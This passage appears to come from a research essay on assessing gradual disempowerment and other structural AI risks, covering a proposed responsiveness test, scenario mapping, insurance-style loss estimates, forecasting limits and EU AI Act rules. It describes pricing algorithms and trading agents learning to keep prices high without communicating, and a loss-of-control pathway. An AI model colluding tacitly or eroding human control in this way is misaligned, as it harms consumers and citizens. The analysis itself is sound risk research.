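An indicator of gradual disempowerment should behave differently if the thesis is right than if its critics are. One candidate is responsiveness, the share of policy changes with clear majority support that a government adopts within four years. Researchers already collect such data. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed American policy changes with public opinion, and found that average citizens had almost no influence once the analysis accounted for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups. Other researchers dispute that conclusion, partly because rich and average Americans usually want the same things.

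The test could run from 2027 to 2037 in 20 democracies. Researchers would rank the countries by how much the share of government revenue from taxes on work had fallen, then compare the top ten with the bottom ten. If the thesis is right, responsiveness will fall further in the top ten. The rival hypothesis is that elections are enough to keep governments responsive, so the average change in responsiveness will be the same in both groups. Both sides would agree beforehand to count a difference of at least 5 percentage points as a success for the thesis.

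Suppose the researchers check 40 proposals per country at the start and 40 at the end, and governments adopt about 40% of them. Each group then has 400 proposals at each date, and the typical chance error in the comparison is

√(4 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 400) = 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The researchers would find a gap of 5 points or more about 15% of the time by chance if the rival is right, and about 58% of the time if the thesis is right and the true gap is 6 points. Finding such a gap would therefore favour the thesis by a factor of almost 4. Someone who gave the thesis a 30% chance in 2027 should raise that to about 62% if the researchers find the gap and lower it to about 17% if they don't.

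Real countries also differ in ways unrelated to AI, which would increase the chance error and weaken the evidence. Governments that already ignore their citizens may be quicker to stop relying on those citizens' taxes, which would produce the same gap for another reason. If revenue from work hardly fell anywhere, the condition would not be met and the test would provide little evidence about either hypothesis.

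### Scenario maps and imagined disasters

Other researchers have proposed ways to explore structural risks before there are enough data for such a test. Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* divides the causes into social conditions that make AI harmful, features of AI systems that change society, and harmful feedback between the two. For example, competition may lead companies to release unreliable systems, and the resulting loss of trust may make it harder to agree on safety rules. Kilian proposes studying such chains of events with scenario mapping, simulation and other foresight exercises.

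In scenario mapping, analysts list the main uncertainties and combine their possible values. Four uncertainties with three values each give 81 combinations. They discard contradictory combinations, such as very slow AI progress with the rapid loss of most office jobs, and develop some of the rest into scenarios. A simulation can then explore how firms or governments might respond in each. This produces a set of possible paths without reliable probabilities. Kilian and colleagues had earlier asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of different AI developments, but such a survey measures opinion. Nobody has yet checked the framework's scenarios against later events.

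*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual loss of control that runs from capable AI, through wide use and lost jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. A government could break this chain by paying people an income, so forecasting the last step means forecasting politics as much as AI. The flowchart can help find places to intervene, but it doesn't show how likely any step is.

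*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) also calls for numerical estimates. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed disaster scenarios, which moves some catastrophes from the third group into the second. Insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate how often each scenario might happen and what it would cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

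The basic model adds up the losses from events that arrive at random, so

expected loss per year = expected events per year × average loss per event.

Suppose underwriters expect a failure of the AI used in most hospitals once in 50 years, at a cost of $20 billion, and a longer failure of the AI that runs payments once in 200 years, at a cost of $200 billion. The expected losses are $0.4 billion and $1 billion a year. An estimate based only on past disasters would be zero for both.

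Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model, which does not test whether underwriters' estimates would be accurate. They hope that detail will expose implausible stories, but Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment suggests that it can also make a story more convincing than it should be. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart may help, though the underwriters still have to read the stories. The method also suits gradual disempowerment poorly, because the loss has no specific date and no obvious price. Underwriters could more easily assess a single step, such as a tax office becoming unable to operate without its AI supplier.

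*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses two hypothetical settings, an electricity grid and a welfare system, to examine how AI agents might cause harm by interacting. On the grid, trading agents might all buy or sell at once, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In the welfare system, agents might end up scoring citizens although nobody had decided to introduce social scoring. The study classifies the risks and includes a set of diagrams, but it does not estimate how often these harms would occur.

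Researchers can still test parts of these scenarios. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing algorithms can learn, without communicating, to keep prices high in a simulated market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues then studied German petrol stations and found that, where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. This supports the scenario's mechanism, although a petrol market is much simpler than a national grid.

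### Are probabilities any use to policymakers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate that of an asteroid strike partly from physics. Forecasters of existential risk from AI have neither suitable past cases nor an established theory, so they rely on personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

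A good record on ordinary questions does not show whose judgement to trust about rare events. Suppose two people forecast 100 unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 0.1%. One forecasts 0.1% for each and the other 1%, which is ten times too high. There is a 90% chance that none happens. The two forecasters' average Brier scores will then be 0.000001 and 0.0001, and both will look almost perfect.

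In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its cause. Like robust decision making, their approach favours measures that would help in many possible futures, such as protecting the free press and strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

Critics reply that building resilience also requires some idea of what may happen, because a country can't keep a human substitute for every AI system and has to decide which failures to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that many people will move into jobs supervising it, which would leave time to adapt.

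Another objection is that some changes cannot be reversed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error, because it would not survive the first error. In gradual disempowerment people might survive, but by definition they would have lost the means to recover. Resilience would therefore have to include protecting those means in advance.

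Unreliable probabilities matter more for some measures than for others. Suppose losing the ability to run public services without AI would do $200 billion of harm, and keeping enough trained staff would prevent this at a cost of $1 billion. The expense is worthwhile on average if the probability of the loss exceeds 0.5%. Two people who put it at 0.4% and 3% would disagree about whether to pay. If the staff cost $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.05% and both would pay. A government that refuses to use any probability still has to decide whether to keep the staff, and so acts as if the risk were above or below the threshold.

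A related dispute concerns timing. The Alignment Forum notes suggest leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help solve it. *Position* urges governments to pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Waiting makes sense if the ability to respond grows faster than the problem. The gradual disempowerment thesis holds that this ability shrinks as the problem grows, so the advice to wait makes most sense for people who already doubt the thesis.

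### Can a law list risks in advance?

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that laws based on risk categories are poorly suited to complex systems because they assume that regulators can list harms in advance and that the causes of harm will stay much the same once the rules are in force. But companies adapt to the rules and may split up or relabel a product to avoid a strict category, and the harm may move to a place nobody is monitoring.

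The European Union's AI Act combines a forecast of where AI will cause harm with a way to correct that forecast. It lists high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. It also requires providers to keep reassessing the risks of high-risk systems, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. The European Commission can add uses to the list.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, relies even less on foresight. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists four broad kinds of risk named in the Act: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to public debate and elections, and harm to children and public well-being. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess these risks at least once a year. A category such as harm to elections can cover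 a method of manipulation that nobody had thought of when the law was passed. However, critics complain that this breadth leaves the meaning of "systemic risk" open to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.

Paz's criticism is strongest against the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that a smaller model that many institutions depend on can do more harm than a larger one that few people use. The threshold would also not cover the combined effect of 10,000 employers that each replace a few workers with a small model.

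Hacker and colleagues would instead judge systemic risk by the scale of the harm, whether it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it is irreversible and whether it can spread in unpredictable ways. These criteria fit gradual disempowerment much better than a count of calculations does. They are harder to apply than a count, which a developer can estimate from the computing power it used, because judging whether a harm is irreversible requires a forecast.

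Paz recommends simulating rules before introducing them and revising them as evidence arrives. The simulations would have the same problems as economic agent-based models, since their results depend on how the modeller expects companies to behave. Paz also doesn't compare how much harm occurs under different kinds of law. Researchers could at least check the claim that companies are designing models to avoid the AI Act's threshold. If they are, an unusually large number of models should have used slightly fewer than 10²⁵ calculations in training.
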